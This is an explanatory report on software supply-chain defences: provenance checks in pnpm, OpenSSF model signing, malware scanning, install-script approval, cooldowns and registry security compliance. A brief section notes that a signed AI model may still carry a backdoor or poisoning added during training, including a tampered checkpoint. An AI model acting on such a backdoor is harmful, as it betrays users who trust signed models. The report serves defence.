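These samples lean towards active projects. Every package needed at least four releases in the period to be included, and in one sample only 13.7% of the randomly drawn candidates qualified. The first sample came from the registries' activity feeds, which favour frequent and often automated publishers. The other three came from a package index and included both popular and randomly drawn packages, but the draw may not have been uniform because the index's order is undocumented. The table covers the first three samples.

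| Registry | Signed provenance or attestations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| npm | 43% of packages | Publishing account for every package |
| PyPI | 40% of packages | No publisher named without an attestation |
| crates.io | None | Publishing account; a trusted publishing record for 13% of packages |
| Maven Central | Sigstore signatures on 0.1% of releases | PGP keys for 99% of packages |
| RubyGems | Sigstore signatures on 5.9% of releases | None that pnpm's rule could compare |

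Popular packages are more likely to have provenance. In the three samples from the package index, 51.4% of popular npm packages had it, compared with 25.9% of the random ones. Projects also tend to keep publishing it once they start. Of 188 packages that had ever attached provenance or an attestation to a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without it.

### How often the rule blocks ordinary installs

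For the live test, Santos-Grueiro ran pnpm 10.29.3 on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the recently updated ones. The recently updated sample reflects roughly a day's publishing on npm, not what people usually install, and 28.4% of its packages had no downloads in the past month. In a new sample drawn a week later, the rule blocked 9.2%.

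Most of the failures came from dependencies. Among popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures came from version 6.3.1 of semver, a small library for comparing version numbers that gets about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its maintainers fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. The next month, one of them applied the fix to the older 6.x line, for people who hadn't moved to version 7, and published it by hand. With the setting on, pnpm compares 6.3.1 with 7.5.2, finds weaker evidence of its origin, and refuses the security fix as a possible takeover.

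Users have mostly worked around this. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn the rule on, of which 994 exempt semver 6.3.1. Exempting a single version is a good approach because the check still applies to all the others. But 290 repositories exempt whole packages. A user who exempted all of axios after pnpm refused the genuine 0.30.3 would also have let in the attackers' 0.30.4.

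One pnpm user proposed comparing releases only within the same major version. A pnpm maintainer replied that an attacker can publish under any major version, and the replay supports that objection. The change would remove up to 59 of the 92 failed installs in the live test, including those caused by semver 6.3.1. It would also allow three of the 17 malicious releases that the current rule flags, including axios 0.30.4.

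Another option is to skip the check for releases above a certain age. No popular package failed under any of the limits tested, from one day to a year, because the releases that had caused the failures were all nearly two years old or older. Among recently updated packages, a 30-day limit cut the failures from 77 to 19. However, an age limit also exempts any old malicious release that nobody has noticed.

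Adding more ranks can create new problems. Newer versions of pnpm rank staged publishing highest, so a package that stages one release has to stage every later one. In a comparison, seven recently updated packages that installed under pnpm 10 failed under pnpm 12, five of them for this reason. The latest version tested, pnpm 12.9.1, can sometimes avoid a failure by choosing an older version of a dependency, but that version may lack a fix.

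### How many attacks the rule could catch

The rule can detect missing evidence only if a package's earlier releases had good evidence. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 of them (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release.

That percentage is uncertain because a single worm can infect hundreds of packages. Two campaigns account for about half of the 289, and without them the share falls to 9.3%. Allowing for this clustering, the study gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%. The rule would have flagged at most 12% of malicious versions. It would have passed 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

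The study's 12 reconstructed incidents include 41 malicious releases. The rule flags 17 of them, in five incidents. This count assumes that the malicious releases had no provenance, which Santos-Grueiro had to infer in two of those five incidents. Over the 90 days before and after each incident, the rule also flags 60 legitimate releases. Of these, 56 are from LiteLLM, which adopted attestations after its attack but also published releases without them.

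The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. For 13, the earlier versions had provenance but no trusted publisher. pnpm checks whether provenance is present, not which repository it names, so the attackers could have built the package in their own repository. The other two are the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have replaced the trusted publisher. None of these attackers seems to have tried to get past the rule, presumably because hardly anyone was checking. If many more people turned the rule on, attackers would have a reason to try.

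A cooldown on new releases would have blocked more of the 41 malicious releases than the no-downgrade rule, which flags 17. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strictly enforced one-day cooldown would have kept out 36, and the rule would have caught the other five. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out all but one, whose removal time is unknown. On these figures, Tom should set a cooldown first and add the no-downgrade rule as a useful extra.

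### Remembering the signer instead

A client could also remember who signed earlier releases and warn the user when the signer changes. Santos-Grueiro tried this on 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, and 75.8% of them raised an alert. Most of those packages had done nothing unusual. The signing certificate for a GitHub workflow includes the branch or tag the workflow ran from, so a project that releases from tags appears to have a new signer each time. Ignoring the branch or tag cut the share of packages that raised an alert to 13.9%.

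Even then, the method would have missed the reconstructed attacks, because none of the malicious releases had a Sigstore signature to compare. Checking whether the npm account has changed doesn't help much either. In all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher the study could identify or infer, the attacker used an account that had published the package before.

The study therefore suggests that maintainers tell the registry how they publish, so that clients don't have to infer it from old releases. If a project's maintainers declared that every release must come from its own repository and workflow, the registry could refuse the same 17 malicious releases before anyone downloaded them. Maintainers would also have to publish fixes for old versions through the workflow. The maintainers of uuid, a library that generates unique identifiers, did this in 2026, when they re-released a security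 fix through their trusted publisher five days after publishing it by hand as version 13.0.1.

Letting a project mark an old line as published by hand would spare it that work, but would let through two or three of the 17. Refusing uploads made with tokens would stop the 20 reconstructed releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 published from stolen accounts. Registries already know which kind of login each upload used. Publishing that information, as Santos-Grueiro recommends, would take them little effort and would help reviewers distinguish a fix published by hand from a release published with a stolen token.

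### Signing a folder of model files

A model is harder to sign than a package because it often consists of several very large files. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent this, but the publisher would then have to sign and distribute many gigabytes again after changing one line of the configuration.

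OpenSSF's Model Signing (OMS) specification signs a list of a model's files. OpenSSF's AI/ML working group released the software in April 2025 and formalised the format that June. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) say it works with models of any format and size.

Suppose the model harbour-surge consists of two weight files and a configuration file. Ines runs the signing program on the folder. The program computes a hash of each file, writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. She can sign with Sigstore, an ordinary key or a company certificate. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, model.sig, and leaves the model unchanged.

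Before Tom downloads the folder, someone edits config.json so that the model reads wind speeds in knots instead of metres per second. Ines's weights are unchanged, but the predictions will be badly wrong. Tom runs the verification program, which first checks the signature on the manifest and then hashes the files again. The hashes here are invented and shortened, since a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

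| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of Tom's copy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 4be1…07c9 | 4be1…07c9 | Yes |
| weights-2.safetensors | a83d…51f2 | a83d…51f2 | Yes |
| config.json | 19c6…e40b | 7d52…9a38 | No |

A single mismatch makes the whole model fail verification. If the attacker also changes the hash in the manifest, Ines's signature no longer matches. The attacker could sign a new manifest under another identity, and that signature would be valid, so Tom tells the program which identity he expects and it rejects any other. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that verification has no sensible default settings, so Tom has to find out from a reliable source which identity Ines uses.

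Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) runs a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. The model passes verification after signing. Red Hat then deletes the configuration file, and verification fails with a signature mismatch.

For very large models, the program can hash pieces of a file in parallel. The manifest format also lets users check only some of the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that this helps when a repository offers the same model in several formats and the user needs only one.

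If another developer compresses harbour-surge to run on a phone, all the weights change, and Ines's signature no longer applies. The developer can sign the new version, but Tom would also want evidence that it came from Ines's model. CoSAI has its own three maturity levels for signing and provenance, meant for organisations that make or use models. The first level covers a signature on one model, the second links a model to those it came from, and the third adds signed details of how the model was made, which a company can check automatically against its own rules.

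OMS doesn't yet handle such chains well. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, said on OpenSSF's podcast in 2026 that under the current format, a model modified many times would have a few weight files and perhaps dozens of signature files. Version 2 should put all the signed claims into a single file. One proposal was to give each claim its own line, but then someone could delete a line they didn't like. The group was still discussing the design.

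### Which hubs sign and check models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that these models have a "Signed" badge and that users can verify them with NVIDIA's public certificate. It illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but does not by itself show that Meta made the model.

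Users who follow the instructions also download the certificate from the NGC service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer who had already saved the certificate would notice, but a new customer probably wouldn't.

On Kaggle, which Google owns, publishers don't have to do anything extra to sign a model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity, obtains a Sigstore certificate and signs the model during the upload. Kaggle then verifies the signature and shows the result on the model's page. Maruseac described the same arrangement in 2026, in which Kaggle's upload library creates the signatures and its servers check them.

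This is convenient, and the history of PGP suggests that convenience matters a lot. But it also gives Kaggle a lot of power. CoSAI claims that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is fair when Ines signs on her own machine and Tom checks her identity himself. But if the hub vouches for her identity, an intruder who controlled the hub could sign another model in her name. The public log would record the signature, but again someone would have to be monitoring the log to notice it.

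Hugging Face doesn't seem to have built OMS into its hub. Red Hat described such an integration in April 2025 as a future possibility, and a year later Maruseac named only NVIDIA and Kaggle as adopters. Publishers can still add a signature file to their own repositories. IBM does this for its Granite models, and *Signature verification* gives the command for checking them against an IBM identity. IBM calls the feature experimental. Users have to install and run the verification program themselves, so most of them will probably never check the signatures.

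Maruseac would like frameworks such as PyTorch, which many programs use to load models, to check signatures automatically and stop if a check fails. That would protect people who have never heard of OMS and catch changes made after the download, which a badge on a website can't do.

### Why a signed model may still be unsafe

Neither a valid signature nor a matching hash can show whether someone poisoned the model before Ines signed it, or whether she built in a backdoor herself. With a package, Tom could at least read the source code. Maruseac points out that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that the problem appears only when somebody runs it.

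CoSAI recommends signing models as early as possible and again on publication, so that an investigator can narrow down when a change happened. A company that signs only on publication would unknowingly sign a model sabotaged during training. Maruseac mentions an intern who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. The training job then restarted from the damaged copy.

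Signed packages, like signed models, can contain malicious code. In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, Pearcy (2025) cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which backdoored files went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid signature. Pearcy recommends scanning a model for malicious code, then using the signature to confirm that the scanned files are the ones in use. Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, but the advice is sound. A scan can find code hidden in a model file but is much less likely to find unwanted behavior that the model learned in training.

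Signatures can also protect claims about a model's behaviour, such as CoSAI's example of a signed statement that a model reached a certain score on a benchmark. Tom would know who made the claim and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the test was any good or whether the model behaves differently on inputs that the test left out. He would have reason to trust a result from an independent laboratory more than one from Ines, whether or not the results were signed.

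## Handling malicious packages and risky installs

Secure logins and valid signatures do little against an attacker who publishes their own package. PyPI (2026) says that most of the malware on its registry arrives as new packages that imitate known names or that the attacker hopes to persuade people to install. Suppose a stranger opens an npm account and uploads tidewize, a copy of Ines's library that also collects saved passwords and sends them to a server. The stranger owns tidewize and could attach accurate provenance to it, so npm has to catch it some other way.

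### Names that look alike

npm can compare the new name with existing ones. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one name into another. Between tidewise and tidewize, it is 1. *ConfuGuard* (2025) reports that npm and PyPI both use distances of this kind to flag packages or reduce users' mistakes.

Names can also mislead by their meaning. *ConfuGuard* gives the example of bz2file and bzip, which are four edits apart. If a registry refused every name within four edits of an existing one, it would have hardly any short names left. Researchers have therefore tried word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. *AgentGuard* (2026) credits this approach to Neupane and colleagues, who sorted name confusion into 13 types, but notes that it still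 has trouble telling malicious packages from honest ones that do related work. An honest plug-in called tidewise-charts, for example, might look suspicious. Checking a package's description and other metadata helps only if the metadata is accurate, and the stranger can copy Ines's description word for word.

On npm, Ines could publish her library in her own namespace, as @inesk/tidewise, and nobody else could publish under @inesk without her permission. A stranger could still register tidewize, and Tom could type that name by mistake.

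If a company's private packages all use a namespace that it also controls on the public registry, outsiders can't publish packages there with the same names. This is a good defence against dependency confusion, which a similarity check can't catch because npm has no list of the company's private names. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* describes a dependency confusion campaign of 176 npm packages.

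### Scanning new uploads

Next, a scanner can read the uploaded code or run it in isolation. Malicious packages are hard to detect this way because they call the same operating system functions as honest ones. For example, the malicious package tidewize uses the internet to send out passwords, while the honest package tidewise may use it to fetch tide tables. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) argues that every detector has to resolve this ambiguity between what code can do and what its author intends.

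At a registry's scale, even a small error rate matters. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. The detector was tuned to wrongly flag only 0.1% of benign packages. Each day, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alerts were real.

Another test used a far more sensitive setting, with a 10% error rate, for a company that used 1,596 packages. The company's security team had an average of 1.24 false alarms a day to check, which is a few minutes' work. The same setting would produce about 250 false alarms a day on the whole PyPI stream.

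The trial can't show how many malicious packages the detector missed, because nobody knows how many there were. A benchmark can, but it understates the problem of false alarms. The npm study used 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 benign ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the benign packages would raise 73 false alarms, few compared with thousands of correct detections. On the PyPI stream, the same detector would raise about 25 false alarms a day while finding two or three malicious packages.

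Some malware goes unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Mass uploads can also disrupt a registry. In March 2024, attackers uploaded so many typosquatting packages that PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads.

### Reports, quarantine and removal

If the scanner misses tidewize, somebody has to report it. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. These are good figures for a small team, but they count only from when a report arrives and exclude the time the package was already online, which for the credential stealer was more than three years.

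PyPI (2024) had earlier charted both periods for each project it removed, and their total was falling from months to hours. A closer view of the response times excluded weekend reports. The slowest case shown took 6,000 minutes, just over four days, and fell on the long Fourth of July weekend. Administrators usually decide quickly once they look at a report. Socket reported in 2024 that more than 95% of PyPI's cases had taken less than a minute to handle. Much of the delay is therefore probably time spent waiting for an administrator, and more staff would help.

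PyPI administrators can also quarantine a suspicious project, which blocks installs while they investigate. They can restore the project if the report turns out to be wrong. This makes it safer to act early, since deleting a genuine project by mistake could break thousands of builds. In the LiteLLM attack, PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, according to its incident report.

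Removing a package from one place may leave copies in another. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined a campaign of malicious Go modules hosted on GitHub and found that Go's module proxy could still have its own copy after a repository disappeared. The researchers counted at least 1,577 malicious artifacts that remained on the proxy in this way. For a smaller group of 390, they had confirmed that GitHub no longer showed the repository a month before they tried the proxy. Go avoids a good deal of risk by having no publishing accounts, but the same design means that whoever removes the source also has to tell whoever runs the proxy.

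### Advisories that a program can read

Removing tidewize from npm doesn't remove it from Tom's laptop, so the registry or a researcher should also publish an advisory. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format puts the advisory's identifier, the registry, the package name and the affected versions in fixed fields. A program can then compare the record with Tom's lockfile and warn him of a match.

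Entry MAL-2026-18748 in OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, for example, reports malicious code in the npm package dsh-notify-focus, with no fix available. That is normal for malware of this kind. With an ordinary flaw, Tom would upgrade to a repaired version, but tidewize never had a safe version, so he would have to delete it and replace every password it could have read.

OpenSSF has collected reports of malicious packages in a public database since October 2023. According to OpenSSF, the database held more than 238,000 reports by October 2026, with contributions from GitHub, Google and several security companies. AWS also publishes detections from its Amazon Inspector service there. Under OpenSSF's rules for the database, a package that only prints a political message or gives security testers a hacking tool doesn't count as malicious, but one that destroys files in protest may.

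GitHub's malware advisories used to focus on npm. In 2026, it imported OpenSSF's reports and extended its coverage to eight ecosystems, which its engineering manager said would otherwise have taken years. Developers who have turned on Dependabot malware alerts now receive the additional warnings automatically. GitHub limits how many reports it imports at once and can reverse a whole batch, which is sensible because one bad batch could send false alarms to many projects.

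A missing advisory is weak evidence that a package is safe. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports on eight malicious packages, some of which had no advisory. Tom's alerts would not have flagged those.

### What the 1.8 million figure counts

Sonatype's index for the second quarter gives 1.8 million as the total number of malicious packages it had logged over the past decade. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) links to that index but wrongly presents the figure as the number of malicious packages requiring human analysis and removal "so far in 2026". ITPro repeated the error, reporting 1.8 million as the number discovered that year.

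Sonatype's earlier publications allow a rough estimate for 2026. *Open Source Malware at the Gate* gives the 2025 figures, and Sonatype (2026) gives those for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter increase is the difference between two totals.

| Period | Newly logged | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 454,600 | 1.233 million |
| January to March 2026 | 21,764 | 1,346,867 |
| April to June 2026 | About 453,000 | 1.8 million |

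On this estimate, Sonatype logged about 475,000 packages in the first half of 2026, roughly a quarter of OpenSSF's figure. Sonatype's total for March is about 92,000 higher than the first two rows would give, so it may have revised its older records. OpenSSF's other statement, that 2026 had already passed 2025, still looks plausible.

Sonatype also uses "malicious" very broadly. Of the packages it logged in 2025, 55.9% involved repository abuse, such as spam links or attempts to collect tokens from TEA, a scheme that pays open source developers in cryptocurrency. Another 27.5% were potentially unwanted applications, which include empty packages. Only 3.9%, or about 17,700 packages, stole passwords or other secrets.

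A few campaigns can dominate counts of malicious packages and distort their growth rates. One called IndonesianFoods published 169,538 npm packages in 2025, using code designed to copy itself every seven seconds. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* attributes most of that quarter's surge to a single automated campaign. Google cites OpenSSF data in which the number of reported packages rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, but the risk to a developer may have risen much less.

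Spam still burdens a registry, which has to store and delete it, but a person probably didn't need to analyse every one of the 169,538 near-identical packages. A better guide for Tom is probably the number of npm malware advisories GitHub published in the year to May 2026, which was just over 6,500, or about 18 a day.

### Keeping a published version fixed

Tom may decide to stay with tidewise 1.0.0 because he has used it for a year without trouble. That is only safe if 1.0.0 stays the same. A registry therefore shouldn't let anyone replace a published file. It also shouldn't let anyone reuse the name and number of a deleted version, because an attacker could then delete 1.0.0 and upload a different file in its place.

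Both rules protect a particular version, not the project's name. If Ines deletes the whole project, a registry can follow both rules and still let a stranger register tidewise and publish 1.0.1. PyPI also has a formal process for giving an abandoned project's name to a new owner.

PyPI had another gap because one release can contain several files, such as the source code and wheels, which are ready-built packages for particular Python versions or operating systems. Nobody could replace an existing file, but a maintainer could add a wheel to the release years later.

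Suppose Ines had published a Python edition of tidewise 1.0.0 two years ago, as source code only. An attacker who stole her token could add a malicious wheel to that release. When a release has both a wheel and source code, pip normally installs the wheel, so Tom would get the attacker's file even though he had pinned version 1.0.0. If he had also pinned the hash of the original file, pip would reject the wheel.

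Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release older than 14 days. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says the registry knew of no attack that had added malicious files to an old release, probably because attackers hadn't realised it was possible. The idea of a time limit had come up in January 2024 but stalled because some projects added wheels to old releases when a new version of Python came out. The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks revived the idea in March 2026.

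PyPI then checked how much work the rule would disrupt. Among its top 15,000 packages, only 56 (less than 0.4%) had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release, but this count covers only one reason for a late upload. A participant in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* posted a broader query that covered every project and every kind of file. It found 1,295 projects that had added a file at least 14 days after a release made since the start of 2025. Pillow, a well-known image library, had once added files after four days, which the new rule still allows.

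Those projects now have to publish a new version instead, which people at a Python packaging meeting in 2026 broadly agreed was acceptable. The burden seems small. An attacker still has two weeks to add a file to a new release, and PyPI could probably shorten that period. In the same query, a one-day limit would have affected 2,478 projects, less than twice as many as the two-week limit.

The change broke some automated tests that repeatedly upload the same old version to TestPyPI, the site where maintainers practise publishing, as participants complained in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*. PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because a client has no standard way to check whether a release is closed. PyPI plans to add one with its next upload system.

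### Install scripts that need permission

Even when a malicious package reaches Tom's machine, the client can avoid running its code immediately. npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, skips dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. The scripts in Tom's own project still run. He can list the scripts awaiting approval with one command and approve or deny them with others. npm saves his choices in package.json, the project's settings file, so his colleagues and his build service can use the same list.

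npm 12 also closes less obvious ways to run code during installation:

- **Native code.** Some packages contain a file called binding.gyp, which tells npm to compile code for the user's machine. npm used to do this even if the package listed no install script. Attackers exploited this in a series of attacks called Miasma, which got past scanners that looked only for listed scripts, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*.
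- **Git dependencies.** A package can ask npm to fetch a dependency directly from a Git repository. That repository could include a settings file that made npm run the attacker's program in place of Git, even if Tom had turned scripts off, as GitHub (2026) explains. npm 12 blocks Git dependencies unless he allows them.
- **Remote URLs.** A package can also point to an archive on any website, outside the registry's scanning and removal. GitHub (2026) lists these among the dependencies that now need explicit permission.

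npm was late to this. pnpm had blocked install scripts by default since January 2025, Robert notes. The new default also leaves one large route open, because tidewize can put its malicious code in the library itself and wait until Tom's program imports it.

Security researcher Paul McCarty warned in Infosecurity Magazine that many developers will approve every blocked script without reading it, because they care more about a working build than about lowering the risk of malware. McCarty also expects honest maintainers to adopt strange workarounds that look like malware, which would make real malware harder to spot.

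The first worry is justified for packages that can't work without their scripts. If npm skips the compilation step of sharp, an image library, the installation succeeds but the program fails later. A hurried developer may well respond by approving everything. The approval tool doesn't help much, because it shows the command each script runs but not whether the script connects to the internet or reads passwords. A contributor has proposed a report that would show this and point out scripts that have changed since the last approval.

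For other packages, however, developers have little reason to approve scripts. npm prints a warning and continues the installation, and Tom's build usually works without the script. The optional strict mode would put more pressure on him to approve scripts, because it stops the installation instead. Even if Tom approves every script today, if an attacker adds one next month to a package that has never had one, the new script will still need his approval.

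Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, supports the change for a different reason. He argues that worms take little effort to modify and rerun, so they don't need to succeed every time, and that it is unrealistic to expect every developer to catch every bad package. A default that only half of developers keep would still slow a worm, because worms need new victims to spread.

Users who had already turned off all scripts with npm's older setting should check it after upgrading. Trent (2026) warns in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that the old setting can make npm ignore the new approval list and report that no scripts are waiting.

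### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A cooldown delays updates to newly released package versions, which gives other people time to find a problem first. GitHub added the option to Dependabot in July 2025 and made a three-day wait the default a year later (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates are exempt, so the cooldown doesn't delay fixes for known flaws. A fix released without an advisory would presumably have to wait like any other update.

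Dependabot's default cooldown applies only to the updates it proposes. Developers who run install commands themselves need a cooldown in their package client. pnpm has had a 24-hour cooldown by default since April 2026, and pip has an optional one.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the three days on a review of 21 widely reported attacks from 2018 to 2026. In most of them, a cooldown could have kept the malicious version out, because registries usually removed it within hours. Santos-Grueiro's result for a one-day cooldown is consistent with this. But attacks on popular packages tend to be widely reported and quickly found, so these samples probably overstate how well cooldowns work for obscure packages.

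Malware can be discovered during a three-day wait even if nobody installs it. GitHub says that maintainers, researchers and automated scanners examine new releases during that time. Amazon's scanner, for example, doesn't need a user to install a package first, and a maintainer may notice a release that she didn't make. Without these checks, if everyone waited three days, the attack would simply start three days later.

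This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The 13 reports about LiteLLM came from users, and if all of them had waited, PyPI might have taken longer to act. But users won't all wait the same length of time, because some install packages by hand, others turn the cooldown off, and the tools' defaults range from one day to three. Early adopters will still find some of the malware that scanners miss, though they risk being harmed by it.

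Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns by making their malware wait. GitHub admits that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Malware that waits a week before acting would outlast a three-day delay if no scanner recognised it, and a longer delay would help only if someone examined the code in the meantime. Companies that rely on cooldowns therefore have a good reason to help pay for scanning.

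## How far registries comply, who checks and who pays

CISA's summit in March 2024 produced the nearest thing to a set of promises under the Principles. In its press release, CISA said that five of the most widely used package registries were taking steps in line with the Principles. The steps it listed include both finished work and plans, and few of the plans had a date.

| Organisation or registry | Step announced in March 2024 | Outcome |
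|---|---|---|
| Rust Foundation (crates.io) | Key infrastructure for signing and mirroring packages | No package signatures by September 2026 |
| Python Software Foundation (PyPI) | Trusted publishing from GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState | Delivered by November 2024 |
| Python Software Foundation (PyPI) | Signed attestations | Delivered in November 2024 |
| Python Software Foundation (PyPI) | An API and tools for reporting and handling malware | Quarantine in use; status of the API unclear |
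| Packagist and Composer (PHP) | A security audit during 2024 | Delivered in 2024 |
| npm | MFA for high-impact packages; tools for provenance and SBOMs | Already in place |
| Maven Central | A new publishing portal, with MFA planned | Portal in use; its own login had no MFA in August 2026 |
| Maven Central | Sigstore signatures; an evaluation of trusted publishing | Signatures accepted; no sign of trusted publishing |

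The Python Software Foundation has the best record. Trail of Bits listed all three new publishers when attestations launched, eight months after the summit. By the time of the summit, npm had nothing left to deliver. Its MFA rule had taken effect sixteen months earlier, when GitHub published *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022), and its provenance tool was almost a year old.

Within the year, the security firm Cure53 audited Packagist, the main registry for PHP, and Composer, the client that PHP developers use. Packagist's *Composer 2.7.7 & Security Audit by Cure53 funded by Alpha-Omega* describes two flaws that let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine through a Git branch with a specially written name. Neither flaw exposed the registry's servers. Packagist promised a fuller report on the other findings.

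Maven Central's result is the most disappointing. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that maintainers who log in to the new portal with a username and password can't add a second factor. They can have one only by logging in through a GitHub or Google account that uses it. MFA support is a level 1 requirement, so Maven Central lacked one of the most basic items more than two years after the announcement.

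Maven Central requires a PGP signature for every file, so an attacker who steals a publisher's password must also sign the files. But an unfamiliar signing key may not indicate an attack, because genuine projects change keys too. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, packages from Apache projects triggered 30 alerts for an unfamiliar signing key, and in 29 of those cases the key was on the project's own list.

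The Rust Foundation planned to begin with a public request for comment on its signing system. In September 2026, crates.io still gave users only a checksum for each file. But in 2025 it had added trusted publishing, which wasn't on CISA's list, and maintainers can now set a package to refuse uploads made with tokens. These two changes may protect more people than the signatures would have.

### Seven registries and five hard requirements

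The table below uses Nesbitt's surveys from August and October 2026, checked against the registries' own announcements where possible.

| Registry | MFA for all maintainers | Phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages | Trusted publishing | Provenance | Regular published security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Offered; required for some | Offered | Offered | Offered | Unclear |
| PyPI | Required | Offered | Offered | Offered | One-off audits at most |
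| RubyGems | Offered; required for some | Offered | Offered | Offered | One-off audits at most |
| crates.io | Offered, through GitHub | Offered, through GitHub | Offered | Absent | One-off audits at most |
| Maven Central | Absent from its own login | Absent from its own login | Probably absent | Offered | Unclear |
| NuGet | Required, through Microsoft | Unclear | Offered | Absent from the registry | Unclear |
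| Packagist | Offered | Absent | Absent | Absent | One audit, partly published |

Only PyPI and NuGet require MFA from everyone, and NuGet was first. In March 2022, it began sending new users who had no second factor to Microsoft's enrolment page, and it extended the requirement to existing users over the next two months. NuGet has no login system of its own, but it was still able to require MFA on the accounts it accepts. crates.io could do the same with GitHub accounts, since it can check through GitHub whether a user has MFA switched on. The Rust community has discussed the idea but hasn't implemented it.

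crates.io is also starting to give users an identity separate from their GitHub username. That opens the way to other login providers, and it would make it harder to argue that crates.io has no accounts and can skip the authentication track.

RubyGems requires MFA from the owners of any package with more than 180 million total downloads. When the rule began in 2022, it covered roughly the top 100 packages. By Cable and Steindler's 1% measure, a registry with about 211,000 packages has more than 2,000 critical ones, far more than the rule first covered. The rule covers more packages over time because a package's total downloads can only go up.

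None of the seven is known to require phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages. PyPI came closest in 2022, when it distributed 4,000 hardware keys to maintainers of top projects, but it also accepts app codes from them. Packagist, which has the emptiest row in the table, plans to make maintainers of its most widely used packages confirm each release with a hardware-backed second factor. That would be stricter than any other registry's rule, but Packagist has set no date for it.

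Trusted publishing is optional on every registry that offers it. Maven Central is marked "probably absent" because it isn't in Nesbitt's August list of registries with trusted publishing. That list also omits NuGet, which does have it, so Maven Central's omission doesn't prove that it lacks the feature. There is firmer evidence that Packagist lacks it, since Laravel Ukraine's *Packagist і Composer* still described trusted publishing, hosted archives and signatures as future features in November 2026.

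Some registries offer less provenance in practice than the provenance column suggests. FOSDEM's *Current state of attestations in programming language ecosystems* counts Maven Central among four registries that have implemented build provenance, yet hardly any of its releases carry even a Sigstore signature. RubyGems began accepting attestations in November 2024, but it was April 2026 before its developers merged a change that creates them automatically for releases from GitHub's build service. NuGet publishers can create provenance too, but GitHub's tool stores it with GitHub and Sigstore, as Lock explains on a .NET blog, so users would have to know to look there.

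"Absent" is slightly harsh for crates.io, which records the repository, commit and run when a workflow uses trusted publishing. But nobody signs that record, so users have to trust the registry that it is accurate.

### Who does the checking

Neither CISA nor OpenSSF appears to have published scores for any registry. Registries assess themselves and have said little publicly about the results. Maven Central told CISA that it would benchmark its security processes against best practices and use the result to set priorities, but it does not seem to have published a score.

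Packagist says level 3 of the authorization track doesn't currently apply to it, because its packages come straight from GitHub and other code hosts. It plans to host the finished archives itself, which would make the build provenance requirement apply. The scheme is flawed here, because a registry that cared only about its score would be better off not hosting them. Packagist deserves credit for treating the harder requirement as a goal.

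Registry security started from a low level. *Taking the Pulse of Leading Software Repositories’ Security* (Chester and Lum, 2023) reports that most of the 11 ecosystems OpenSSF surveyed in 2022 did no security testing of their own code or infrastructure, although all were interested in it or had plans for it. Most also didn't think it was their job to find malware in packages, partly because they lacked the staff and worried about false alarms. Two had no plans to require MFA. The answers came from the registries themselves or from someone who knew them well. Chester and Lum hoped to repeat the survey a year later, which would have allowed a comparison of registries before and after the Principles.

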